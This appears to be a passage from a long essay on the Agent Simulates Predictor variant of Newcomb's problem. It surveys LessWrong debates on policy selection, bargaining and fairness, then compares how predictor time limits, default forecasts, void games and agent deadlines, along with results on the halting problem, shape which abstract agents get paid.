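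For example, suppose the agent runs for a million stages, the predictor runs for a thousand, and the agent chooses its policy at stage ten. The predictor can simulate the first ten stages and see which policy the agent chose, so its forecast depends on that policy. At stage ten the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, and it can expect to get the million if it chooses a policy of predictably taking one box. By stage one million it could calculate what is in the box, but its policy is already to take one box.

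The agent can do even slightly better against the 95% rule by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%. The box is then always full, and the average payoff is just under $1,000,050. If another predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the best policy is to one-box every time.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because everything depends on the choice of f, and he gives no rule for choosing it. An agent that stops too early may choose a foolish policy because its probabilities are still chaotic, while one that stops too late already knows the forecast. His results also describe only the agent's long-run behavior as n grows, and the agent takes longer to start behaving sensibly if f grows more slowly.

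In a related puzzle that shows the conflict more clearly, someone asks you for $100 because a distant digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, they would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay in the odd case. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying looks good. Demski's agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). To make the agent pay for easier digits too, its designer must make it choose earlier, when it takes wilder possibilities seriously.

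Richard Ngo asked in a comment whether the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the stage at which it chooses its policy. Martín Soto answered that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but that the agent then knows even less when it makes the first decision. He concluded that there is no general solution, because an agent that chooses too early hasn't learned enough and one that chooses too late has learned too much. Some choices of f may still work well for the problems an agent is likely to meet. Stuart Armstrong suggested having the agent look for such problems at the beginning and decide as soon as it finds one. Demski replied that the inductor's first probabilities aren't good enough to recognize them.

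Demski also thinks no choice of f works for a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent must sometimes try policies at random to learn what they do, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as one of these experiments. If the agent could prove that crossing is disastrous, it would cross only as an experiment, which would make the claim true. By an argument like Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove the claim, so it stops crossing except as an experiment. A slower f only postpones this. Demski was fairly sure of the result but hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

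### Keeping the forecast unproved

Nesov tried to give the agent its own reason to avoid learning the forecast too soon. In his version, the predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes and forecasts two-boxing if it fails. If the predictor's proof system is sound, a forecast of one-boxing is always true. The agent uses the diagonal step against the predictor. It searches up to M steps for a proof that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and two-boxes if it finds one.

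If the agent found such a proof, it would two-box and the forecast would be false, which soundness rules out. So the agent can't prove within M steps that the forecast is one-boxing. It may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Nesov hoped that the agent would find this proof early and act on it, and that its reasoning would then be simple enough for the weak predictor to follow.

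Slepnev asked whether the predictor would just forecast two-boxing. Nesov answered that the agent only has to avoid proving the forecast outright, while the conditional statement stays provable. Wei Dai said that neither he nor Slepnev understood this. If the predictor does forecast one-boxing, the record of its run is a proof that it does, and an agent that checks every proof up to a sufficient length must find it. Wei Dai didn't see how the diagonal step could keep the agent from finding this proof unless that step made the predictor forecast two-boxing.

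Nesov replied that the agent decides before it has used enough steps to simulate the predictor. M is very small compared with the number of steps the agent could take. This answers Wei Dai's objection, but it also means the agent gets the million by leaving its extra computing power unused, like the self-timing agent in the limited predictor problem. If M is large enough to cover the predictor's whole run, Wei Dai is right and the box stays empty.

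Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose decisions it should keep unproved. Nesov suggested that the agent might keep all sorts of facts unproved, as long as it could still prove how they depend on its own act. He thought this combination might even be what it means to gain control over an event. But he left open the problem of formalizing the analysis and proving that both the agent and the predictor one-box.

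### Learning to one-box

If the agent meets the predictor repeatedly, one-boxing in one round can lead to a full box in the next. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies decision problems through learning theory, took this view in an exchange with Demski. If the predictor always forecasts that the agent will repeat its previous choice, two-boxing on a full box gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round. This is worthwhile only to an agent that values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent now.

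Demski asked about agents that care that little about the future. Kosoy answered that if the predictor's first guess is fixed in advance, such an agent is right to two-box in every round, because the first round matters most to it. Demski agreed about that version but thought it missed a problem with the last round. The agent then has no future to protect, so even a weak predictor can foresee that it will two-box, and it finds the box empty. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and may lead the agent to stop one-boxing in many earlier rounds.

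Demski proposed letting both sides think before the first round, so that the predictor is likely to get even that round right. Kosoy objected that one can't assume both that the agent is much more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor is right in the first round, since the agent could compute the forecast and do the opposite. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and would then also learn that one-boxing brings full boxes. Demski replied that the agent could contradict the forecast but has no motive to. He added that the agent could spend some of its thinking time practising on small problems of the same kind, and learn that it is sometimes better to decide early, while the predictor can still follow it.

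Kosoy found the idea of deciding early fairly reasonable, and described a learner that could do it. The learner plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which stands in for Newcomb's problem, with cooperation corresponding to one-boxing. In each round the predictor sees the learner's current state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the learner runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to run. Otherwise the prediction may be wrong, and the predictor might, for instance, defect by default.

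This learner can discover the rule "if I run no expensive programs and cooperate, the predictor cooperates". The rule guarantees the payoff of mutual cooperation, so the learner comes to follow it. The learner might also discover a rule that describes exactly how the predictor's output depends on the learner's state. That rule alone guarantees only the payoff of mutual defection, because it doesn't specify which state the learner will be in.

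Repeated play is a good solution when the problem repeats. It is less informative about a single choice, because an agent whose choice today influences tomorrow's box has an ordinary causal reason to one-box. Demski accepted that one can treat many single problems as repeated ones, since an agent can learn from similar problems just by thinking about them. But he didn't want to have to train an agent many times on each specific problem first.

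### Naming a number from 0 to 10

A bargaining game shows the same disadvantage without any boxes. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. If the total is higher, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an updateless agent that can simulate the human perfectly.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the game from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They credit it to Slepnev, but Wei Dai couldn't find it in the work they cite and believes he was the first to use it against updateless decision theory.

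The human can't simulate the agent, but knows that it is an excellent predictor. Whatever the human writes, the agent will foresee it and write the number that pays best in response:

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | any number | $10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise $0 | $0 |

So the human writes 9 and the agent writes 1. The human doesn't write 10 because the agent would then get nothing no matter what it wrote, and would have no reason to write 0.

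The human can do better by writing the higher number even if the agent's predictions are imperfect. In a smaller version of the game from the same post, the numbers have to add up to 3 or less, and each player effectively chooses between 1 and 2. Writing 1 always brings the human $1. Writing 2 brings $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the agent writes 2. If the agent foresees the choice with probability p, writing 2 pays $2p on average, which is more than $1 if p is above one half.

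Several commenters compared this to Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still prevent the crash. A rock on the accelerator would do just as well, because it can't respond either. On this view, the advantage comes from being unable to respond, not from stupidity as such. Economists have long known that a player can gain by visibly giving up options.

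One commenter asked why the agent doesn't turn itself into one that always writes 9. That works against an opponent who responds to it, but two players who both write 9 get nothing. A card with "9" written on it can't adapt to anything, and somebody has to decide which number to put on it, so that person's reasoning is part of the game.

The agent could instead adopt a policy of refusing bad offers. If it always wrote 5, whatever it foresaw, a human who knew this would also write 5, and each would get $5. Or, when it foresaw a 9, it could write 1 half the time and 6 the other half. Writing 9 would then bring the human $4.50 on average, so a human who knew the policy would do better to write 5, provided the agent answers a 5 with a 5.

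But a human who doesn't know the policy, or doesn't believe in it, may still write 9, and the agent then gives up money for nothing. This risk is much smaller in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gains nothing from an empty box and so has no reason to hold out. A policy of one-boxing loses there only if the predictor fails to foresee it, so a method that solves Drescher's problem may still do badly in bargaining.

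### Is the problem fair?

No agent does well on every problem, because someone could invent a problem that punishes agents for using any given decision theory. Defenders of one-boxing therefore distinguish fair problems from unfair ones. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a successor of updateless decision theory, calls Newcomb's problem fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, and the predictor ignores how the agent reaches its decision.

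Chris Leong argued in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* that this defence no longer works for Drescher's problem, because the weak predictor is reliable only for sufficiently simple agents. Two agents that both one-box may then get different payoffs if one uses much longer reasoning to reach its decision.

Wei Dai replied that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that this one captures something about bargaining. He didn't think it was impossible to solve, so he saw no reason to define fair problems in a way that excludes it. Leong suspected that an agent that did well on this problem would do badly on others. Wei Dai answered that if one theory does well on such problems and another does well on the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory.

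That answer works only if the agent identifies the problem before it has computed the forecast, and by a method that the weak predictor can follow. Otherwise the predictor can't foresee which theory the agent will choose. Demski raised this difficulty against Armstrong's suggestion.

Slepnev sided with Leong on the narrower question. He had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. The three turned out to be basically equivalent, and Drescher's problem belongs to none of them. But Slepnev hadn't found any class of fair problems that contains ordinary programs without oracles, so the exclusion may be due as much to his definitions as to the problem itself.

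Another commenter defended the problem's fairness by imagining a long series of such problems, in which the agent and the predictor can each work out everything that happened earlier. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it eventually learns any regular policy from the agent's record, whatever the source code looks like. The payoff then depends only on the policy, as fairness requires. This is a reasonable defence of the series, though it doesn't cover the first few rounds, before the predictor has learned anything.

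### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement comes from different versions of the problem. Drescher's agent always simulates the predictor before it decides, and no agent that does this can get the million. If simulating the predictor is optional, the question is whether the agent can decide when to stop thinking. The proof-searching agents discussed here have no way to decide that, apart from limits their designers set.

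A proof that Nesov's agent and its predictor both one-box, with explicit numbers of steps for each, would show that an agent can use its own reasoning to stop in time. The proof would also need to cover cases where nobody has told the agent which part of the world is the predictor. Policy selection still needs a rule for choosing f that works on problems its designer didn't have in mind. If Soto is right, no such rule works for every problem, and we would need to know which mistakes are worse in the problems that agents actually face.

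Little of this work is recent. LessWrong's topic page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists eight posts, none from 2025 or 2026, although a March 2026 post, *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?*, links to Demski's proposal. Slepnev put both Drescher's problem and the number game on an early list of open problems in decision theory. Thirteen years later, a commenter revisited the list and judged that both were definitely still open.

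## What time limits, defaults and a duty to decide each cost

Whoever sets up the problem must choose the predictor's step limit N, its default answer for agents it hasn't finished simulating by then, and whether the agent has a deadline of its own. Each choice changes how much money different agents get and leaves some agents misjudged or excluded.

Time limits, defaults and a duty to decide can all be compared in Newcomb's problem with an opaque second box and a predictor that simulates the agent for N steps. An agent is prompt if it chooses within N steps, and late if it chooses afterwards. The default matters only to late agents, because the predictor doesn't need one for prompt agents. Prompt agents therefore get $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing under every default.

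### Presuming that late agents take both boxes

With Slepnev's default, no agent gains by being late, but only one-boxers lose by it. A two-boxer gets $1,000 however long it thinks, while a one-boxer that needs N + 1 steps instead of N gets nothing instead of a million dollars.

This default prediction also tends to come true. An agent that knows it has passed step N also knows that the box is empty, and evidential and causal decision theorists agree that it should take both boxes, as they do when the box is transparent. Two-boxing is therefore a consistent prediction for agents that want money and know they are late, but one-boxing isn't, because an agent that knows the predictor has presumed it to be a one-boxer will take both boxes too.

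A late agent of this kind in a sense no longer faces Newcomb's problem. Neal requires that, given either act, nothing the chooser knows should change how likely the forecast is to be right. But the late agent knows that the forecast is right if the agent takes both boxes and wrong if the agent takes one.

If the predictor keeps N secret, the agent can't be sure it is late. Suppose the agent assigns probability r to having finished in time. One-boxing is then worth r × $1,000,000 on the evidential calculation, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 either way, so one-boxing is better whenever r is above 0.001. A secret limit keeps slow agents one-boxing, but those that are late still get nothing.

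A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable* proposed the same default for a different reason. The predictor fills the box only if it succeeds in predicting one-boxing, which gives the agent an incentive to be predictable. The box stays empty whether the prediction failed because the agent was too slow or because it deliberately hid its intentions.

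One could object that the rule punishes thinking. Neal makes a similar complaint about Nozick's rule against choosers who toss a coin. He calls it an unmotivated restriction and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. The objection is weaker against the step limit, because the rules need some default for an unfinished simulation, and this one is chosen because it makes stalling unprofitable.

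### Presuming that late agents take one box

The opposite default spares the slow one-boxer, who now gets $1,000,000. It also pays $1,001,000 to any agent that stalls and then takes both boxes. Such an agent is easy to write:

```
def staller():
    wait(N + 1)
    return 2
```

The staller only needs to count past N, without running or understanding the predictor, because once it is late it knows what the predictor has assumed. A two-boxer that chooses at step N gets $1,000, but if it waits one more step it gets $1,001,000.

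If every agent learned this trick, the predictor would forecast one-boxing for all of them and be wrong every time. The default helps honest, slow agents only while few others exploit it.

### Filling the box at random

The predictor could instead fill a late agent's box with some probability q. A late one-boxer then gets 1,000,000q dollars on average, and a late two-boxer gets $1,000 more:

| Probability q of a full box | Late one-boxer | Late two-boxer |
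|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.999 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Stalling beats prompt one-boxing only if 1,000,000q + 1,000 is more than 1,000,000, which requires q to exceed 0.999. Almost any random default is therefore enough to deter one-boxers from stalling. But agents that would take both boxes anyway gain by stalling at every q above zero, and at q = 0.001 stalling already doubles their expected payoff.

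The random default has two advantages. An agent that waits past N to falsify the forecast no longer knows which forecast it has to falsify. The predictor can also be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, which Neal requires and allows the predictor to randomize to achieve. Suppose a fifth of each group decides after N. If the predictor presumes that these late agents two-box, it predicts 80% of the one-boxers and all of the two-boxers correctly. If it randomizes with q at one half, it predicts 90% of each group correctly.

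That balance won't last if the two-boxers notice that stalling earns them more. Once they all stall, a predictor with q at one half predicts only half of them correctly. Lowering q to one sixth makes the accuracies equal again, at about 83%, but a stalling two-boxer still gets $167,667 on average. Only setting q to zero, which is Slepnev's default, removes the incentive to stall.

### Calling the game off

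A predictor that hasn't finished could also declare the game void and take both boxes away, so that late agents get nothing, whatever they choose. Compared with Slepnev's default, this costs the late two-boxer $1,000 and makes no difference to the late one-boxer.

In exchange, the predictor never makes a false forecast, but only by excluding every agent it would have had to guess about. Neal remarks that Newcomb's problem would be uninteresting if the conditions removed everyone inclined to think carefully, and a void rule with a small N comes close to doing that.

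If the organizers compensated late agents with $2,000 for a void game, a would-be two-boxer would stall to collect it. A one-boxer would stall only for more than $1,000,000. Without compensation, neither would have a reason to stall.

### Answering "no prediction"

A predictor that may answer "no prediction" never has to guess. The choice between allowing that answer and using a default has an exact parallel in work on the halting problem. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) compares programs that test whether other programs halt. None of these testers can succeed on every program. On the hard cases, some answer "I don't know", some never answer, and some answer wrongly.

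Valmari shows that a trivial edit turns a tester that can answer "I don't know" into the other kinds. Replacing "I don't know" with an endless loop means the tester never answers on those programs. Replacing it with "no" makes the tester wrong about the ones that halt and right about the ones that don't, and replacing it with "yes" does the reverse. The same is true of a Newcomb predictor. Changing "no prediction" to "two-boxing" makes it wrong about late one-boxers, and changing it to "one-boxing" makes it wrong about late two-boxers. The edit determines which agents the predictor gets wrong, but adds no information about any of them.

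Bergstra and Ponse (2007), in *Execution architectures for program algebra*, show that for some programs neither "true" nor "false" is a correct forecast, so the forecaster needs a third answer. In their model, a program can query a forecasting unit about whether the rest of its run will halt. The unit can reply "true", "false" or M, for "meaningless", and the program continues from a different instruction in each case. Suppose a program loops forever if the reply is "true" and stops if it is "false" or M. Either definite reply would be wrong, so the unit has to reply M, and the program then stops.

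They also describe the best possible forecaster for programs whose only basic instruction is this question:

1. Replace every question in the program with the fixed answer "true". If the program would then halt, reply "true".
2. Otherwise, replace every question with "false" and suppose that the program has just received that reply. If it would fail to halt, reply "false".
3. If neither reply works, answer M.

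No forecaster can correctly reply "true" or "false" where this one replies M, so Bergstra and Ponse's unit needs the third value to handle the rebel. The procedure also covers a conformist, a program that halts if the reply is "true" and loops if it is "false". Either reply would be correct, so the unit needs a rule to break the tie, and Bergstra and Ponse chose to prefer "true".

In their halting example, M can direct the program to another instruction. Newcomb's predictor can't do this, because the second box has to hold something. Suppose it holds m dollars when there is no prediction. A late one-boxer then gets m and a late two-boxer gets m + 1,000, so stalling and then two-boxing pays more than prompt one-boxing if m is above $999,000. Setting m to $500,000 has the same average effect as filling the box half the time. The third answer lets the predictor avoid a wrong prediction, but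 the organizers still have to choose a payoff for it, and that payoff creates the same incentives as a default.

### What the forecasting constraint removes

Bergstra and Ponse build a small Newcomb system from the same parts. A decision unit plays the predictor and fixes its answer first. A rational agent then replies "true" for one-boxing or "false" for two-boxing, and the program stores a score from 1 to 4:

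| | Decision unit answered "true" | Decision unit answered "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent replies "true" | 3 | 1 |
| Agent replies "false" | 4 | 2 |

The scores are in the same order as the dollar payoffs. If the two units are independent, "false" is better in both columns, and the agent should two-box. Bergstra and Ponse then require the decision unit to forecast the agent, which they formalize by deleting every run in which the two answers differ. Only the scores 3 and 2 remain, and "true" becomes the better reply.

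They conclude that the paradox comes from treating these as one system. The constraint changes which runs are possible, rather than just adding information about the decision unit.

This explains well why neither argument addresses the other, but it leaves out how a decision unit could satisfy the constraint. The runs with wrong forecasts are deleted by stipulation, and no machine deletes them. A predictor with a step limit satisfies the constraint for prompt agents because it has observed their choices. For late agents it gives a fixed answer, as if the two units were independent. The same game therefore contains both systems, and the agent's running time determines which one it is in.

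### Setting N against the agent's deadline

Now suppose the agent must choose within T steps. If N is at least T, every agent that meets the deadline is prompt, so the default never applies to it and stalling is impossible. Making N larger than T adds nothing, because the predictor can stop its simulation at T.

If N is smaller than T, the agents that choose between steps N + 1 and T are late. Suppose the deadline T is 1,000,000 steps, and three one-boxers need 1,000, 50,000 and 900,000 steps to choose. With Slepnev's default and N at 10,000, only the fastest gets its million. With N at 100,000, two do. All three get it only when N reaches 900,000.

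These agents are all slow, which is weak evidence of how well they reason. A short time limit favors agents whose programmers did the thinking in advance, like the program `return 1`, over agents that reason from first principles, like Slepnev's.

N is measured in the agent's steps, but the predictor may need several of its own steps to simulate one of them, so N also has to allow for this overhead. Suppose the predictor needs 20 steps for each of the agent's, and both machines have a million steps. The predictor can then simulate only the first 50,000 steps of the agent's run. To simulate the whole run, it needs 20 million steps, plus a few to get started.

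On some machines the overhead grows with the length of the run. *A Turing test for free will* cites a result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that time proportional to T² is enough to predict any decider with a deadline of T. For a deadline of a million steps, that is a constant times a trillion steps.

The predictor might save time by answering "no prediction" in a few hard cases and using shortcuts in the rest. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that such hard cases always exist for deterministic systems that never give a false answer about whether a program halts within T steps. For each such system, there is a program on which it must say "don't know" if the system runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a fixed constant.

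The hard case is another contrary program, which runs the system on the program's own code, stops at once if the answer is "doesn't halt in time", and otherwise loops forever. The constant c leaves it just enough steps to stop. Either definite answer would be false, so the system can answer only "don't know". The program then loops forever, so it doesn't halt within T steps.

An outsider who knows that the system is never wrong can work out the answer from this argument in a minute, however large T is, but the system itself can't give it without running for nearly T steps.

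A long time limit adds little computation for quick agents, because the predictor stops as soon as the simulated agent has chosen. Most of the computation goes to slow agents. If 99% of agents choose within 1,000 steps and the rest run to a limit of a billion, simulations average about ten million steps, and the slow 1% account for nearly all of them. The organizers also have to wait longer for each slow agent.

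### Requiring only that the agent chooses eventually

A milder rule would require every agent to choose eventually, with no deadline. This excludes endless deliberation, including the kind that results when an agent and an unlimited simulator simulate each other. It also excludes Scriven's unlimited avoider if he would wait forever for an equally patient predictor.

But the rule gives the predictor no usable step limit. For any fixed N, someone can submit an agent that counts to N + 1 and then takes one box. That agent obeys the rule, but it hasn't chosen by step N.

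The predictor might try to set N according to the length of the agent's code. There are only finitely many programs of each length, so some number of steps is enough for all those that ever halt. No program can calculate such a number for every length, however:

1. Suppose a program could do this. Take any other program and use its length to compute N.
2. Run it for N steps. If it stops, it halts.
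3. If it is still running, it will never stop, because every halting program of that length would have stopped by now.
4. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Examining the code as well as its length doesn't help, if the method has to return a number for every program it is given.

The predictor could simulate each agent without a time limit, relying on the promise that every agent eventually chooses. If the promise held, the predictor would always finish and be right. But nobody could say in advance when the boxes would be ready, and a single agent that never chose would leave the predictor running forever.

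### Checking the duty from the code

The organizers would therefore like to inspect the code and reject agents that never choose. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no checker is right about every program, though for any single program some checker is right. Valmari adds that correcting a checker one program at a time will never remove all its errors, because every checker fails on infinitely many programs.

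Valmari considers languages in which a program can end with a block of raw data, and asks whether programs halt when given their own code as input. Drawing on earlier work by Nancy Lynch, he shows that every "I don't know" tester fails on at least a fixed share, greater than zero, of the programs up to any large enough size. How large that size must be depends on the tester, but the share doesn't.

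The result depends on the programming language. Valmari imagines a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless its first half consists of spaces. Nearly all programs in that language halt immediately, so a checker that only counts the spaces fails on a vanishing share of them, but it is no better at judging programs anyone would want to write.

Real computers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, as Bergstra and Ponse point out. A machine without outside input that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. If its complete state fits into b bits, it has at most 2ᵇ states, so a run of more than 2ᵇ steps never ends. But even with only 300 bits, this limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, too many to run in practice.

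Another option is to restrict the language used to write agents. Bergstra and Ponse give the example of a machine with a tape and four instructions: copy the leftmost string of bits, test for a 1, move right, and return to the start. It is possible to decide whether any given program in this language halts, but no program written in the language can do so, because those four instructions are enough to build a program that does the opposite of what the decider predicts.

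For Newcomb's problem, a more useful restriction is to allow only loops that fix their number of repetitions before they start. Every agent then halts, and a predictor written in an unrestricted language can simulate any of them to the end. No agent written in the restricted language can contain a complete copy of this predictor. If one could, an agent could run the copy on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted, which would make the predictor wrong.

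This predictor always answers and is always right, and the organizers can check that an agent follows the rule by reading its code. But they have to turn away every agent that doesn't fit the language, including many that would have chosen in time. They can admit an agent that searches for proofs up to a fixed length, but Slepnev's self-timing agent would have to be rewritten, because it keeps searching until it finds the proofs it needs.

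### Cutting the agent off

A time limit is easier to use than a checker because the organizers don't need to know whether a program would ever finish. They let any program run for T steps and impose a default act if it hasn't chosen by then. *A Turing test for free will* gives the example of a dog that must fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment. Failing to decide in time then counts as "no", which makes the decision computable.

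The default act may be one-boxing, two-boxing or a forfeit. In *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable*, one participant suggests requiring the player to choose within an hour or get nothing, and thinks this doesn't change the gist of the problem. Another adds that an agent stuck in a loop can't stop the universe, so something happens to the boxes anyway.

If N is at least T, the predictor sees the whole run, including any default act imposed at the time limit. A program that does nothing then earns $1,000,000 if the default is one-boxing, $1,000 if it is two-boxing, and nothing if it is a forfeit. When the default is one-boxing, the duty to decide has little force, because doing nothing earns as much as the best decision.

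An agent can also supply its own fallback, as Slimepriestess had Marion do. A commenter asked how Marion would find the best fallback, since that seems to require having already solved the problem. The organizers have the same difficulty when they choose a default act for a game without already knowing the best choice.

### When the two defaults disagree

If N is smaller than T, the predictor has to answer before it has seen whether the clock will cut the agent off. An agent that never decides then receives both defaults, one in the box and one in its act:

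| Default prediction | Default act | Payoff to an undecided agent | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-boxing | two-boxing | $1,000 | right |
| two-boxing | one-boxing | $0 | wrong |
| one-boxing | one-boxing | $1,000,000 | right |
| one-boxing | two-boxing | $1,001,000 | wrong |

When the defaults disagree, the predictor is wrong about every undecided agent, and the error can hurt either side. With one combination, the agent loses everything because of two rules it had no part in setting. With the other, it gets the highest payoff in the game without doing anything.

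Making the defaults agree corrects the forecasts only for agents still undecided at step T. Agents that choose between steps N + 1 and T may still do the opposite of what the predictor presumed. If both defaults are two-boxing, an agent that chooses one box during those steps still gets nothing. If both defaults are one-boxing, an agent can still wait until after step N, take both boxes by step T, and get $1,001,000.

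The mismatch can occur even when N equals T if the predictor is carelessly programmed to simulate the agent's code for T steps without the clock. If the agent is still undecided after those steps, the predictor uses its default prediction without checking what the clock will do. To avoid the mismatch, the predictor has to simulate the agent together with the clock or use the default act as its default prediction.

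Some people object that any deadline changes the question from which choice is best to which choice is best for someone who may not finish thinking. For an outside observer who compares agents, the halting problem hardly matters, because a prompt one-boxer does at least as well in this game as any other agent unless the rules reward stalling. An agent inside the game has to decide which calculations to run, and must account for the time and effort they take. A deadline makes this constraint explicit, but one that is too short excludes the careful deliberation that Newcomb's problem was meant to test.

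### The designs side by side

The table assumes an opaque box and deterministic agents. "Right" refers to the forecasts the predictor actually makes. Stalling pays if it earns more than one-boxing promptly.

| Design | Always answers? | Always right? | Agents it excludes or overrides | Does stalling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on either side | no | yes | none by rule, but some runs never end | no |
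| Limit N, late agents presumed two-boxers | yes | no, wrong about late one-boxers | none | no |
| Limit N, late agents presumed one-boxers | yes | no, wrong about late two-boxers | none | yes, $1,001,000 |
| Limit N, late agents' box filled with probability q | yes | no, wrong about some late agents | none | only if q is above 0.999 |
| Limit N, late games void and unpaid | no | yes | all late agents | no |
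| Limit N, "no prediction" puts m dollars in the box | no | yes | none | only if m is above $999,000 |
| Agents must choose eventually, predictor has no limit | yes, but at no known time | yes | agents that never choose, which no general check can identify | no |
| Agents written in a language where every program halts | yes | yes | all agents that don't fit the language | no |
| Clock at T, N at least T, clock included in the simulation | yes | yes | overrides agents still undecided at T | no |
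| Clock at T, N below T, both defaults two-boxing | yes | no, wrong about late one-boxers | overrides agents still undecided at T | no |
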